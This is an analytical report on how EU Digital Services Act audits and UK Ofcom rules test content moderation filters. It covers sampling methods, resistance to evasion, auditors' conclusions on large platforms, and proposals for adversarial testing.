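A company can calculate its accuracy by counting every decision as correct unless a user gets it overturned on appeal. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, warn that this figure improves when the company grants fewer appeals. With 47,000 successful appeals against a million removals, accuracy would be 95.3%. If the company granted half as many, it would rise to nearly 98%, and more wrongly removed posts would stay down.

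Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, would use the same records to show that a company's moderation is less accurate than it promised. When a company reverses a removal on the original evidence, it concedes a mistake, so these reversals give a minimum number of wrongful removals. A company that promised an error rate of at most 3% and then reversed 4.7% of its removals this way would have broken its promise, even if every decision that nobody appealed was correct. Similarly, user reports that the company confirms set a maximum for its recall. If a company made a million removals and later confirmed 140,000 reports of posts it had missed, its recall can't be above 88%.

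The method needs no sampling, but it can only show that a filter is bad, not that it works, because users may not have reported its errors. It is also theoretical and untested, and the DSA doesn't require companies to commit to an error rate in advance. User reports are especially weak evidence about evasion, since a post in coded language may reach only readers who welcome it.

### Sampling what the filter left up

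To estimate precision, people only have to label a sample of what the filter caught. For recall on a live service they have to search everything it left up, where violating posts are rare. Wei and colleagues calculate how many posts, *n*, people must label to estimate a share *p* of violating posts to within 20%, with 95% confidence:

*n* = (1.96 / 0.20)² × (1 − *p*) / *p*

If one remaining post in a thousand breaks the rule, that takes about 96,000 labels. On the platform with 10 million daily posts, only about one remaining post in 10,000 breaks the rule before the evasion starts, so it takes about 950,000. The person who labelled comments for Wei and colleagues did roughly 600 an hour. At that rate, 950,000 labels would take almost 1,600 hours.

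Stratified sampling reduces the labeling work. A second classifier scores the remaining posts and sorts them into groups, from least to most suspicious. People label a few posts from each group, then more from the groups where, judging by the first labels, extra ones would improve the estimate's precision most. In the keyword experiment, this cut the labels needed from 2,247 to about 940. On six Reddit forums, it cut the number of labels by 15% to 42%.

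A poor second classifier doesn't bias the result, because people make the final decisions and each group is weighted by its size. But it does reduce the amount of human review saved. This is likely when people try to evade the filter, because a post that gets past the filter may well get past the second classifier too, and it is then among millions of posts that both classify as harmless.

An adversarial test largely avoids this search because the testers start with posts they know break the rules. A regulator who also wants to know how much violating content gets through on the live service still needs samples from that service.

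The first audits under the DSA used much smaller samples than these. Sekwenz and colleagues compared 19 early risk assessment and audit reports and found that the methods varied widely and that many reports explained them poorly. The accounting firm EY typically tested 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from, and at least 15 more if it found an exception. Even if all 25 are correct, the true error rate could be as high as 11%, because a system with that error rate would still get all 25 right about 5% of the time (0.89^25). A sample of 25 may be enough to check whether staff follow a procedure, but it's far too small to measure a filter's accuracy.

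Sekwenz and colleagues want auditors to sample posts separately for each risk, cover the languages and countries concerned, and justify the sample size. Before an election, for instance, auditors would draw several samples in the languages of the countries that are voting. This would be a clear improvement, although the authors have not tried it on a platform. The samples would still include only posts that people upload, so a new trick for evading filters would hardly show up while few people use it.

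### When the company knows the test

A common objection to compulsory tests is that companies soon learn them. If a regulator publishes 5,000 altered posts, a company can train its filter on them and score 95% the following year, while its recall on new alterations stays at 62%. This can also happen by accident, because published test items easily end up in training data.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a related problem in ordinary audits. If a company has tuned its filter to a known audit set, the filter can score well without the audit revealing that the score is misleading. The same happens when the filter, the reviewers and the auditors all misread the rule in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues recommend adversarial test sets and items that the company has not seen, and expect these to reduce the problem without removing it.

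Test items can be kept secret only for a while. When testers send posts through the live service, the company receives them and may be able to identify them in its records, so a regulator should assume that the company knows an item once the testers have used it. Permanent secrecy would also be unfair to a company that fails, because it could not dispute the labels or see what to fix. It makes more sense to keep new items secret until the testers have scored them, then show them to the company and replace them.

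In red teaming, testers invent new attacks as they go instead of using a fixed set. The results depend on the testers' skill, as FAR.AI's comparison of expert and random attacks showed. A regulator can reduce but not remove this problem by giving every company's testers the same number of hours and attempts.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on a fixed test alone, but fixed tests are still useful. A filter that fails on published tricks can be beaten by anyone who looks them up, and a set that stays the same lets a regulator compare companies and years. The best arrangement is probably to use both a published set and a new one that is kept secret for a time. A company that scores 95% on the published set and 62% on the secret one has mostly tuned its filter to the published set.

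New items may also be harder than last year's, which would lower the score of a filter that hasn't changed. Testers can allow for this by running both sets on a reference filter that nobody updates. If the reference filter's recall falls from 50% to 40% while that of a company's filter falls from 70% to 65%, the new items are harder and the company's filter has probably improved.

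## What the EU Digital Services Act requires auditors to test

The DSA requires a very large service to deal with people who manipulate it, and an outside auditor to judge every year whether the service has done enough. No article requires the service or its auditor to attack the service's filters. Whether the auditor can judge this without testing the filters depends on a few lines in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which supplements the DSA with rules for these audits.

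### From the risk assessment to the published audit

Under Article 34 of the DSA, the company must assess the systemic risks of its service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. According to the text of the article in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, the company must consider how its moderation systems affect the risks and whether "intentional manipulation" of the service makes them worse. The article's examples of manipulation are inauthentic use and automated exploitation. A drug seller who respells product names to beat a filter arguably counts as manipulating the service too, though a company could reply that the article is about fake accounts and bots.

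Article 35 then requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Possible measures include changing moderation processes and testing and adapting algorithms. The company chooses which to use, so if it is worried about evasion, it can test its filter on rewritten posts or hire more moderators instead.

EUR-Lex's *Digital Services Act*, an official summary of the audit rules, explains that the company must then pay for an independent audit under Article 37 at least once a year. The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each of the company's duties under the DSA's third chapter, which contains all the articles mentioned so far, and on each commitment the company has made under the DSA's voluntary codes. The audit therefore covers a hate-speech filter at least twice, under Article 15, which requires the company to publish indicators of the filter's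 accuracy and error rate, and under Article 35, where the filter is one of the measures against illegal content. Each conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative conclusion on a legal duty makes the auditor's overall opinion on the DSA negative.

Article 42 gives the company three months from receiving the audit report to publish it, together with the risk assessment and the measures taken. The company may remove passages that could create significant security vulnerabilities, probably including a list of the spellings that got past its filter. The first report can take up to 16 months after the Commission notifies a company that its service is very large, because the audited period starts four months after the notice and the auditor has a year from then.

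### What the auditor gets to see

Hartmann and colleagues could only send texts to the filters they studied and read the scores. Article 5 of the audit regulation gives auditors much more access. Before the audit starts, the company must describe its internal controls, explain its algorithms, and hand over its benchmarks and all the measurements it has made to monitor compliance. During the audit, it must give auditors access to its data, IT systems, testing environments, premises and staff, and provide the resources they need to run tests. An auditor could ask engineers to run 500 rewritten posts through a test copy of the filter and check how close it came to catching each one it missed.

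The test copy may not behave like the live filter. The European Commission anticipated this and treats an error in the testing environment as a "misstatement", the same term it uses for false or missing data in the company's reports. Auditors must choose methods that keep the risk of overlooking a misstatement low.

This access extends only to what is necessary for the audit, and a company might argue that a particular test isn't. The company and the auditor have to agree on a procedure for such disputes in their contract. According to recital 11, the company should not influence which tests the auditor chooses. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.)

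### When the auditor has to run a test

The audit regulation distinguishes two ways of gathering evidence. A test is a measurement, experiment or other check. A "substantive analytical procedure" means drawing conclusions from information, for instance by studying logs, policies and error statistics. Article 10 sets this minimum:

| What the auditor examines | Analysis of information | Tests |
|---|---|---|
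| The company's internal controls for each duty | Always | Always |
| Compliance with each duty, including the algorithms involved | Always | If the auditor has reasonable doubts or thinks tests necessary |
| Information the company has to publish | Always, for material errors and omissions | No separate rule |

Articles 13 and 14 set similar rules for auditing the company's risk assessment and its measures against risk. Auditors must examine whether the risk assessment identified the risks properly, including those specific to a country or language, and whether the company tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. They must also examine whether the measures are effective and compare how the company dealt with the risk before and after introducing them. In both cases they must test whether the internal controls are reliable. They have to test the measures themselves, including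 any algorithms, only if they have reasonable doubts or think it necessary.

Recital 30 sounds much stricter than the binding articles. It says that methods for auditing algorithms "should include tests", such as reproducing the company's accuracy figures, trying the system in a simulated environment, and testing the live system, "including through data scraping or adversarial testing". Recital 24, on the protection of minors, adds that auditors should assess whether the company has appropriate measures for detecting adversarial use of its service. But recital 27 is closer to the binding articles, saying only that auditors should perform tests "in certain cases".

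Reasonable doubts can come from the auditor's professional scepticism, from outside indications such as Commission guidance, or from events during the audit such as a crisis. Relying on such doubts to prompt tests works badly for detecting evasion. The invented filter catches 80% of ordinary hateful posts but only 40% of rewritten ones. If the company has measured only the first figure, nothing in its records looks suspicious, so the auditor may have no doubts and never run the test that would reveal the second.

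The grounds for doubt in Article 10 are only examples, however, and Article 14 allows auditors to use research published by vetted researchers, who have special access to platform data under the DSA. Nothing prevents an auditor from treating other published research as a reason for doubt. For example, evidence that commercial filters handle implied hate badly is good reason to question a similar filter. But the rules let the auditor decide whether the doubt is serious enough to justify a test.

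### Is a moderation filter an internal control?

The answer decides whether the auditor has to test the filter in every audit or only in case of doubt.

On the narrow reading, the filter is separate from the company's internal controls over it, such as the quarterly measurement of errors, a manager's sign-off on the result, and the rule that a sudden rise triggers a review. The auditor must test these controls in every audit, perhaps by checking whether staff carried out the last four measurements. The filter itself is a measure against risk, so the auditor has to test it only if there are reasonable doubts or the auditor thinks a test is necessary.

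The broad reading starts from Article 2, whose definition of an internal control covers "any measures, including processes and tests" that the company maintains to monitor and ensure compliance. A company that must limit the spread of illegal content relies on its filter to do so, which makes the filter look like such a measure. Recital 28 supports this reading by accepting that an algorithm can be part of the controls. If the filter is an internal control, the auditor must test it in every audit, whether or not anything looks wrong.

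The narrow reading fits the text better. Article 14 separates measures against risk from the controls that "monitor the application" of those measures, and the distinction would mean little if every measure were also a control. Recital 28 also lists content moderation systems, along with recommender and advertising systems, among the algorithms that are themselves the subject of a duty. But it doesn't rule out that a system can be both the subject of a duty and a control. Some filters clearly are controls, such as a second classifier that searches for violating posts the company's main filter missed. The auditor would have to test that classifier every time.

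Even the broad reading doesn't require auditors to run an adversarial test. The definition of a test covers running a sample of ordinary posts through the filter, and adversarial testing appears only as an example in a recital. The sampling rules also favour ordinary posts, because Article 12 requires samples to be representative and an adversarial test set deliberately over-represents the posts most likely to get past the filter. The requirement doesn't forbid such a set, but an auditor who wants an uncontroversial method will probably choose the ordinary sample.

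A better argument for adversarial testing rests on the auditor's duty to decide whether the company's measures are effective, not on the definition of a control. The auditor must reach that decision with "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence based on sufficient evidence. If the company's own risk assessment names evasion as a serious risk and the filter is its main measure against it, it is hard to see how an auditor could be highly confident without any evidence about posts altered to evade the filter. That evidence could come from the auditor's own test or from a reliable test by the company. The argument is weaker where the company relies less on the filter, because an auditor could then conclude that user reports and human moderators make up for the filter's weaknesses.

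Auditors must always assess whether the published error rates contain material errors or omissions that would mislead readers, and recital 30 suggests reproducing the accuracy figures independently. An auditor should therefore question a figure like YouTube's reported recall of 0.15%. But an auditor can confirm all these figures without learning how well the filter handles evasion.

### The company's own benchmarks

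The auditor also needs a standard to judge the filter against. The DSA doesn't set one, and Article 10 of the audit regulation requires auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks the company supplies.

Suppose a company's benchmark is at least 75% recall on ordinary hateful posts. Its filter meets the benchmark with 80%, but the auditor finds that recall falls to 40% on rewritten posts. If the auditor considers the company compliant but the benchmark too narrow, the correct conclusion under recital 16 is "positive with comments". The company gets a recommendation to improve, and the duty still counts as fulfilled.

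The auditor isn't completely bound by the company's benchmark. The company may not influence the audit methods, and a measure that meets a weak benchmark can still be ineffective under Article 14. But an auditor who gives a negative conclusion has to defend a stricter standard than the client's, and the law sets no minimum for recall under attack. A company whose filter misses many altered posts may still have taken reasonable and effective measures overall.

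The Commission received 44 replies when it consulted on draft audit rules in May 2023, according to the explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023), the version sent to the Council. Audit firms warned that they would struggle to set criteria without benchmarks from the companies or anyone else, and that this could make results hard to compare and compromise the firms' independence. Some respondents suggested that third parties should set the criteria, possibly through technical standards. The final rules solve the firms' immediate problem by requiring companies to share their benchmarks with auditors, but they do little for comparability because two platforms can still choose different benchmarks.

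### Firms that have already tested the filter

Outside specialists hired to attack a company's filters before an audit have an independence problem if they want to audit the same company. Article 37 bars firms that have provided non-audit services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and the European Commission explains in recital 8 that such services include one-off "third-party tests on the performance of content moderation systems" for the company's internal purposes. Having audited the company's financial accounts does not disqualify a firm.

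The rule exists because a firm that told the company in March that its filter was robust would be reluctant to find the opposite in September. But it also keeps the people who know the filter's weaknesses best out of the audit. The auditor can hire other specialists as subcontractors, each of whom must meet the independence requirements. It can also read the earlier test report, since Article 5 entitles it to the company's measurements, and decide how far to trust the report.

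### What the Commission itself can order

The Commission can investigate without waiting for the yearly audit. Under Article 67 it can demand information from the company and from others who may know about a suspected breach, and under Article 68 it can interview people who consent. Article 69 allows it to inspect the company's premises. During an inspection, its officials and appointed experts can require explanations of the IT systems and algorithms and question key staff (text in Prighter's *Chapter 4 — Implementation, cooperation, penalties and enforcement*).

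Article 72 is the most useful of these powers for testing a filter. The Commission can order a company to give access to its databases and algorithms and explain them, and can appoint independent experts and auditors to help, according to Prighter's *Monitoring actions*. These experts would answer to the Commission and wouldn't depend on the company for their next contract.

None of these articles mentions adversarial testing. Access to an algorithm should logically include permission to run it on new inputs, but a company could argue that it only has to show and explain the system. The powers are also discretionary, so the Commission's experts may not examine a filter for years. If the Commission orders an audit under Article 72, it may apply the same audit rules or impose others, according to its memorandum. It could therefore require an adversarial test in an individual case without changing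 the general rules.

### Smaller platforms and companies that sell filters

A platform with 44 million monthly users in the EU does not have to assess systemic risks under Article 34 or undergo an audit under Article 37. Unless it is a micro or small enterprise, it must still publish the error rates of its automated moderation under Article 15, but no auditor has to check them. National regulators, called Digital Services Coordinators, can demand information from such platforms and inspect their premises, according to legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*. They are more likely to do this after a complaint or scandal than as a routine check on filters.

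The DSA's audit duty doesn't cover companies in their role as sellers of filters to other websites. The DSA regulates intermediary services, which carry or store what users provide, and it requires audits only of individual services that the Commission has designated. Google Search is designated, but the audit doesn't extend to the text-moderation tool that Google sells to other websites. The same is true of the other commercial filters that Hartmann and colleagues tested, even where the vendor also runs a very large service.

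An audit can reach a vendor indirectly if a very large service uses its filter. The service must then help the auditor obtain information the vendor holds, and recital 13 gives suppliers of IT solutions as an example. But this duty falls on the service, so if the vendor refuses to open its model, whether the service can force it to depends on their contract. The auditor's conclusion would also concern only that service. If a hundred smaller forums use the same filter, a spelling trick that works on one will probably work on most of them, but nobody is required to look for it.

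### Whether current reform proposals would change this

None of the EU's main digital proposals of the past year appears to change the audit rules.

*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) lists what the Digital Omnibus of November 2025 amends: data protection law, cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act. The DSA isn't among them. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, is consumer law. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes how the proposal would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty duties on matters such as manipulative design.

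The Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026 to protect minors on social media, video platforms, games and AI chatbots. It deals almost entirely with how services are designed rather than with the content on them, according to Dreyer in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, so moderation filters are not its main concern. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that regulators would enforce it through the existing DSA and AI Act structures. The yearly audit covers the DSA's own duties and its voluntary codes. Because the KIDS Act would be a separate law, its duties would become part of that audit only if lawmakers added them.

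A draft resolution of the European Parliament (2025) called on the Commission to provide "guidance, criteria, benchmarks and a clear framework for independent audits". The Commission could do this without a new law because the DSA already empowers it to set audit methods. It could amend its own regulation to move adversarial testing from recital 30 into Article 10, provided that neither Parliament nor the Council objected. It must in any case evaluate the whole DSA by 17 November 2027.

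## What the Digital Services Act audits have tested so far

The audit rules let auditors decide how hard to test a filter, and in the first two rounds most of them tested lightly. They read policies, interviewed staff, checked samples of records and confirmed that features existed. Researchers who studied the reports found little independent testing, let alone attempts to get forbidden posts past a filter. But auditors describe their methods so vaguely that a few such attempts may have gone unreported.

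### Auditors and their conclusions

The first 19 audit reports appeared in late 2024. Zornetta (2026) compared all of them in *Beyond Self-Reporting* and found that three large accounting firms had conducted most of the audits. EY audited ten services, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat. (Zornetta counts nine for EY, but the other firms audited only nine of the 19, which leaves ten.) Deloitte audited LinkedIn, Bing, Booking.com and the fashion retailer Zalando, while KPMG audited TikTok, AliExpress and Amazon's store. X chose FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia chose a smaller specialist firm, Holistic AI.

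In the second round of audits, in late 2025, 23 services published reports. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that only two of the original 19 services, AliExpress and X, had changed auditors. X had replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO.

The conclusions look better in the second round. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that 79% of conclusions on individual duties were positive, up from 72%, and 6% were negative, down from 11%. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it is partly describing its own work. Its percentages also exclude duties on which an auditor gave no conclusion, which are often the ones the Commission is investigating. Nineteen of the 23 services still received a negative overall opinion, mostly because a single failed duty is enough to produce one.

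The results were worse than average for the duties that matter most for filters (2025 reports, in per cent):

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish moderation figures, including error rates (Article 15(1)) | 43 | 30 | 22 | 4 |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32 | 45 | 5 | 18 |
| Take effective measures against them (Article 35(1)) | 30 | 43 | 9 | 17 |

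Some auditors commented that companies had not published accuracy and error rates for their automated moderation, or that the published figures did not match internal data. KPMG found that companies still had trouble linking their Article 35 measures to measurable controls.

Sources differ on how many duties the services failed. Zornetta's table for 2024 shows no failed duty at 11 of the 19 services, but KPMG counts 16 services with a negative overall opinion that year. This is probably because Zornetta lists many negative conclusions as "partly compliant". On Article 15(1), her three "not compliant" and three "partly compliant" services make up 32% of the total, almost exactly KPMG's share of negative conclusions.

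### How auditors examined moderation

Zornetta found that auditors checked individual cases more often than the controls meant to prevent mistakes. Most checked the published moderation figures by reading documentation, interviewing staff and comparing samples with internal data.

Such checks can uncover errors. Deloitte applied Zalando's method to Zalando's internal data and got different numbers from those the company had published. At LinkedIn, Deloitte could not reach a conclusion because the company had no documented list of the processes and systems behind its figures. EY found that YouTube had missed its own four-day target for 14% of the statements of reasons it sent to the Commission. These are failures of record-keeping and reporting, though, and a company could fix them all without improving its filter's ability to detect hateful posts.

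In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel looked for more ambitious methods in the 2024 reports, such as trying to get round a platform's safeguards or sending it many notices about illegal content and recording its response. Testers had sent such notices under NetzDG, an earlier German law on illegal content online. Holznagel instead found entries like EY's check of Facebook's reporting form, in which EY inspected a submission and confirmed that the sender had received a receipt. EY did not explain whether it had tried different inputs, dummy accounts or versions of the form.

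Auditors can address evasion by reviewing documents alone, as EY did in its audit of YouTube. EY inspected the reasoning in YouTube's risk assessment and concluded that the company had appropriately assessed how intentional manipulation affects its risks. This is evidence that YouTube had considered manipulation, but not that its defences would withstand it.

KPMG came closer to testing a filter at TikTok. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that KPMG tested whether TikTok's moderation system automatically blocks advertisements containing banned keywords. This test at least put inputs into the system and checked the outputs. KPMG would only have had to repeat it with respelled keywords to make it adversarial.

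### Skipped duties and borrowed definitions

EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties in 2024, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. Both sets included the duties to assess systemic risks and to take effective measures against them, so neither auditor judged whether the platform's filters were an adequate defence against illegal content.

EY said it lacked enough evidence for an opinion because the Commission, which was investigating Meta's compliance with these duties at the time, might hold significant contrary evidence. Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for declining to give an opinion on these grounds. A company may remove sensitive passages from the published report, but that doesn't entitle the auditor to skip the examination. Meta hadn't withheld anything either, since EY wrote that the company had cooperated fully.

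The objection is even stronger for testing, which auditors must do once they have reasonable doubts. Holznagel counts the opening of an investigation among the outside indications that should raise such doubts. On that reading, EY and KPMG should have responded to the Commission's proceedings by testing more, but both firms responded by not reaching a conclusion.

Where auditors did reach a conclusion, they often used the company's own definitions. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law. For each duty, EY used the DSA's wording as its criterion and added Meta's definition if there was one. Facebook, for instance, counts users as frequent posters of manifestly illegal content after seven infringements in a year and then blocks them for 24 hours. Holznagel found no case in which EY explained why one of Meta's definitions was too weak, but he considers it useful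 that the public can now read them.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, BDO's 2025 audit of X, defines this as acting in accordance with X's policies. Under that definition, X complies whenever it follows its own policies, even if they are disproportionate.

### No assurance on algorithms

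In its report on YouTube, EY wrote that it gave no assurance "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in EY's other reports, in KPMG's report on TikTok and in Deloitte's on LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may not consistently work as intended and may reproduce the biases of their programmers, which Holznagel considers a reason to examine them.

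He is mainly concerned with recommender systems, which choose what users see, but moderation filters are algorithmic systems too. Despite the disclaimer, auditors did examine some algorithms. EY, for example, inspected the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender system to check that its main parameters matched the published description. But a positive conclusion from such an audit is not assurance that the company's filters work, because the auditor has expressly declined to give any.

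### FTI's audit of X

FTI took a different approach when it audited X in 2024. Its team included a machine-learning specialist, and it reached conclusions on risk assessment and risk reduction even though the Commission was already investigating both. Its overall opinion, published in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*, was negative.

FTI found that X's transparency report lacked detail on the accuracy of its automated moderation tools and their safeguards, and that X's risk assessment did not properly cover manipulative actions. It judged X's measures against systemic risks ineffective, partly because X did not measure whether its controls worked and had not adapted its measures to its algorithms. FTI also found signs that X enforced its rules differently for accounts with many followers.

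These findings show that an auditor can criticise a platform's moderation without attacking its filters, by asking the company for its measurements and finding that it has none. FTI's summary recommended that X better measure the effectiveness of its controls, though not specifically against people who try to evade them. Albert describes most of the shortcomings behind FTI's negative conclusions as procedural, and he worries that even a critical audit can reduce safety to a checklist of documents and controls.

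FTI also missed a discrepancy between two public sources, X's transparency report and the Commission's database of moderation decisions. The report listed 19,828 automated actions for breaches of X's terms, but the database contained no decision that X had marked as automated. FTI passed X on the duty to send its decisions to the database. Zornetta infers that FTI checked whether X sent them but not whether they were accurate or complete.

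X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks. It argued that the law was unclear and that the Commission might take a different view. It then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on ten duties under investigation, including those on which FTI had been most critical.

### One entry in detail

BDO's entry on Article 15(1) shows what an audit of automated moderation can involve. BDO quoted the whole article as its criterion, including the part on accuracy and error rates, and then took 11 audit steps.

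BDO began by asking X about the report and learned that it was public, clear and machine-readable. In the other ten steps, BDO inspected the published report or the website that carried it. It confirmed, for instance, that the report gave the number of orders from national authorities, notices from users, complaints and reversed decisions. Two inspections concerned automated moderation. BDO confirmed in one that the report gave the number of notices processed automatically, and noted in the other that the report contained information about the use of automated tools and the training of moderators. BDO did not mention accuracy, error rates or safeguards in any of the 11 steps. Its conclusion was "positive", and it made no recommendations.

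A year earlier, FTI had failed X on this duty, partly because X's report lacked the error rates and safeguards. X may have added them in the meantime, but BDO didn't record whether it had, so a reader can't tell whether X improved its report or BDO checked less.

BDO could have done more within an ordinary audit. It could have looked for the error rates, asked how X calculated them, and tried to reproduce them by having trained people label a sample of posts and comparing their labels with the filter's decisions. This would have been especially worthwhile at X, which later reported a recall of 98.7%, the highest of the eight large platforms that Trujillo and colleagues compared.

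An adversarial test would have started from the same labelled sample. Suppose that it contained 400 hateful posts and the filter caught 392 of them, or 98%. The auditors rewrite all 400, check that each is still hateful, and run them through a test copy of the filter. If it now catches 240, recall has fallen to 60%, give or take about five percentage points. BDO could then have told X and the Commission that a figure of 98% was correct for ordinary posts but a poor guide to what happens when people try to evade the filter. (These numbers are invented.)

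X might still have passed on Article 15(1), because the law doesn't require companies to publish a separate figure for altered posts. The result would matter more under Article 35(1), which requires effective measures, but BDO gave no conclusion on that duty or nine others. Its report therefore contains no record of a check on the filters' error rates and no judgement on whether the filters are effective enough.

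The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. BDO wrote that no occurrences had been reported under this duty in the ten months it examined, so here too it assessed only the design of X's process and did not test how it worked in practice. It's surprising that a platform of X's size had no such case, and an auditor could have looked for some in the company's data.

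### The same duty, examined in different ways

Solarova and colleagues studied whether auditors examine the same duty in the same way. They compared four reports from 2024, three by EY (on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram) and one by KPMG (on TikTok), on three subjects: users' control over recommendations, the ban on profiling minors for advertising, and the ban on targeting advertisements with sensitive data. Two researchers read each report in full, and the team then recorded the auditors' methods, evidence, stated limits and conclusions for each platform and subject.

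Audits under the Digital Services Act have differed widely in how they tested platforms. To check whether YouTube users could change their recommendations, EY compared the recommendations before and after a change of settings. For Facebook and Instagram, EY only confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach, using nearly identical wording for both. KPMG said it could not establish whether TikTok's settings had worked properly throughout the year, because it lacked evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to its system.

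EY's check of how YouTube recognises minors is the closest parallel to testing a moderation filter, since both systems classify people or posts and make mistakes. EY wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube correctly separates minors from adults, but it gave no accuracy figure and did not describe how it validated this. Facebook avoided the question of accuracy by relying on the age users state.

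Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube received positive ones based on claims without supporting statistics. If that pattern holds more widely, auditors have an incentive not to look too closely, because their clients get better results when they don't. But four reports from only two firms are too few to establish this. The researchers describe the four as all the first-round reports on major social media platforms, but they left out the report on X, whose auditor was the most critical. They also worked from the public versions, which omit confidential annexes with technical detail.

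As a remedy, the researchers propose that auditors create simulated users, have them follow a planned course of behavior and record how the platform responds. To test a moderation filter, the simulated users could post forbidden material and keep changing it until it gets through. The researchers designed this method for recommendations and advertising and did not try it on moderation.

### The 2026 reports

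Some companies had not published their third-round audit reports by 1 December 2026. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that in this round auditors were due to examine the voluntary code on disinformation for the first time and could use the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors as a benchmark. Early accounts of the round focus more on companies' risks and auditors' conclusions than on how auditors tested filters, so they are weak evidence either way about adversarial testing.

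The companies describe problems that call for such tests. Scott and Jahangir report that AliExpress finds it increasingly hard to tell fake reviews from real ones because of generative AI. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but it is unclear how much AI-generated material it missed. The number of labels is weak evidence of detection quality unless someone also estimates recall, both on ordinary videos and on those altered to hide their origin.

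The clearest conflict between a company and its auditor concerns Pornhub. The company again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe alternatives and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected the argument in its second finding of non-compliance. On 26 March 2026, between FTI's two findings, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Pornhub and three other pornography sites were failing to protect minors (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying*). The Commission had opened its proceedings in May 2025, so FTI was again willing to judge a duty that the Commission was investigating. But its finding concerned a safeguard that the company openly refused to adopt, which is much easier to establish than the poor performance of an existing safeguard.

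### Why auditors hold back

Auditors' caution is understandable because they must reach reasonable assurance without an agreed benchmark for an effective filter. Zornetta explains that this means positively confirming that a company's information is correct in all important respects, not just reporting that nothing suspicious came up. Auditors have few precedents for giving this level of assurance on anything as hard to quantify as a company's moderation.

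Holznagel thinks that interpreting unclear law is part of an auditor's job, and that any disagreements between auditors, like those between lower courts, help to settle what the law means. This is convincing for words such as "frequently" or "timely", but less so for filters, because an auditor can't determine whether 60% recall under attack is enough by interpreting the law.

The European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong, advises auditors in many cases not to give a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is investigating. It cites the evidence that the Commission may hold. Albert believes that the firms also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. FTI, for example, found that X's public archive of advertisements met the DSA's requirements, but in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in part because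 the archive lacked essential data.

These reasons justify withholding a verdict more than they justify not testing. An auditor who is unsure what the law requires can still measure a filter's recall on ordinary and altered posts, report both figures and the method, and let the Commission decide whether the results are good enough.

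## Testing duties in the United Kingdom and Australia

Auditors under the DSA had no agreed standard for an effective filter. Ofcom has tried to write one, but only for deciding which detection tools it may force a service to use. It spent well over a year considering whether a third party should have to test those tools first, and in May 2026 it advised the government not to require this. Australia requires companies that offer generative AI to carry out testing, but lets them do it themselves.

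### What a technology notice can require

Most UK online safety rules leave the choice of filter to the company. A company that follows the measures recommended in Ofcom's codes of practice counts as compliant, but it may take other measures if it records them and explains how they meet its duties. However, section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom issue a technology notice ordering a particular platform or search engine to use an accredited tool against terrorism or child abuse content. For child abuse content, Ofcom can instead order the company to use its best endeavours to develop or find a tool that meets the minimum standards.

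Ofcom may not use a code to recommend that services scan private messages, but its account of the Act explains that a notice can cover child abuse content in both private messages and public posts. A notice about terrorism can cover only public content. Parliament included the accuracy standards to reduce the risk that such a tool flags lawful material, which matters more when the material is private correspondence.

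Before ordering a company to use an accredited tool, Ofcom must get a report from a "skilled person", an expert it appoints, then warn the company and hear its objections. It must also consider how common the illegal content is on the service, how the tool would affect free expression, privacy and journalism, and whether something less intrusive would work. The requirements can last up to three years, and the company may combine the tool with human moderators.

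Developers apply for accreditation voluntarily. If none apply or none pass, Ofcom can't order any service to use a tool. Ofcom shaped much of its advice to avoid that outcome.

### The two-stage proposal of December 2024

Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation* proposed an audit of documents for every tool, with independent performance testing as a possible second stage for those that passed. The audit would cover four principles:

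- Technical performance: how well the tool detects illegal content, and on what data the developer measured this.
- Fairness: whether the tool is biased against particular groups, and whether people can understand its decisions.
- Robustness: whether it keeps working over time, under heavy demand, after a failure and under attack.
- Maintainability: whether the developer can keep it accurate as the software and the threats change.

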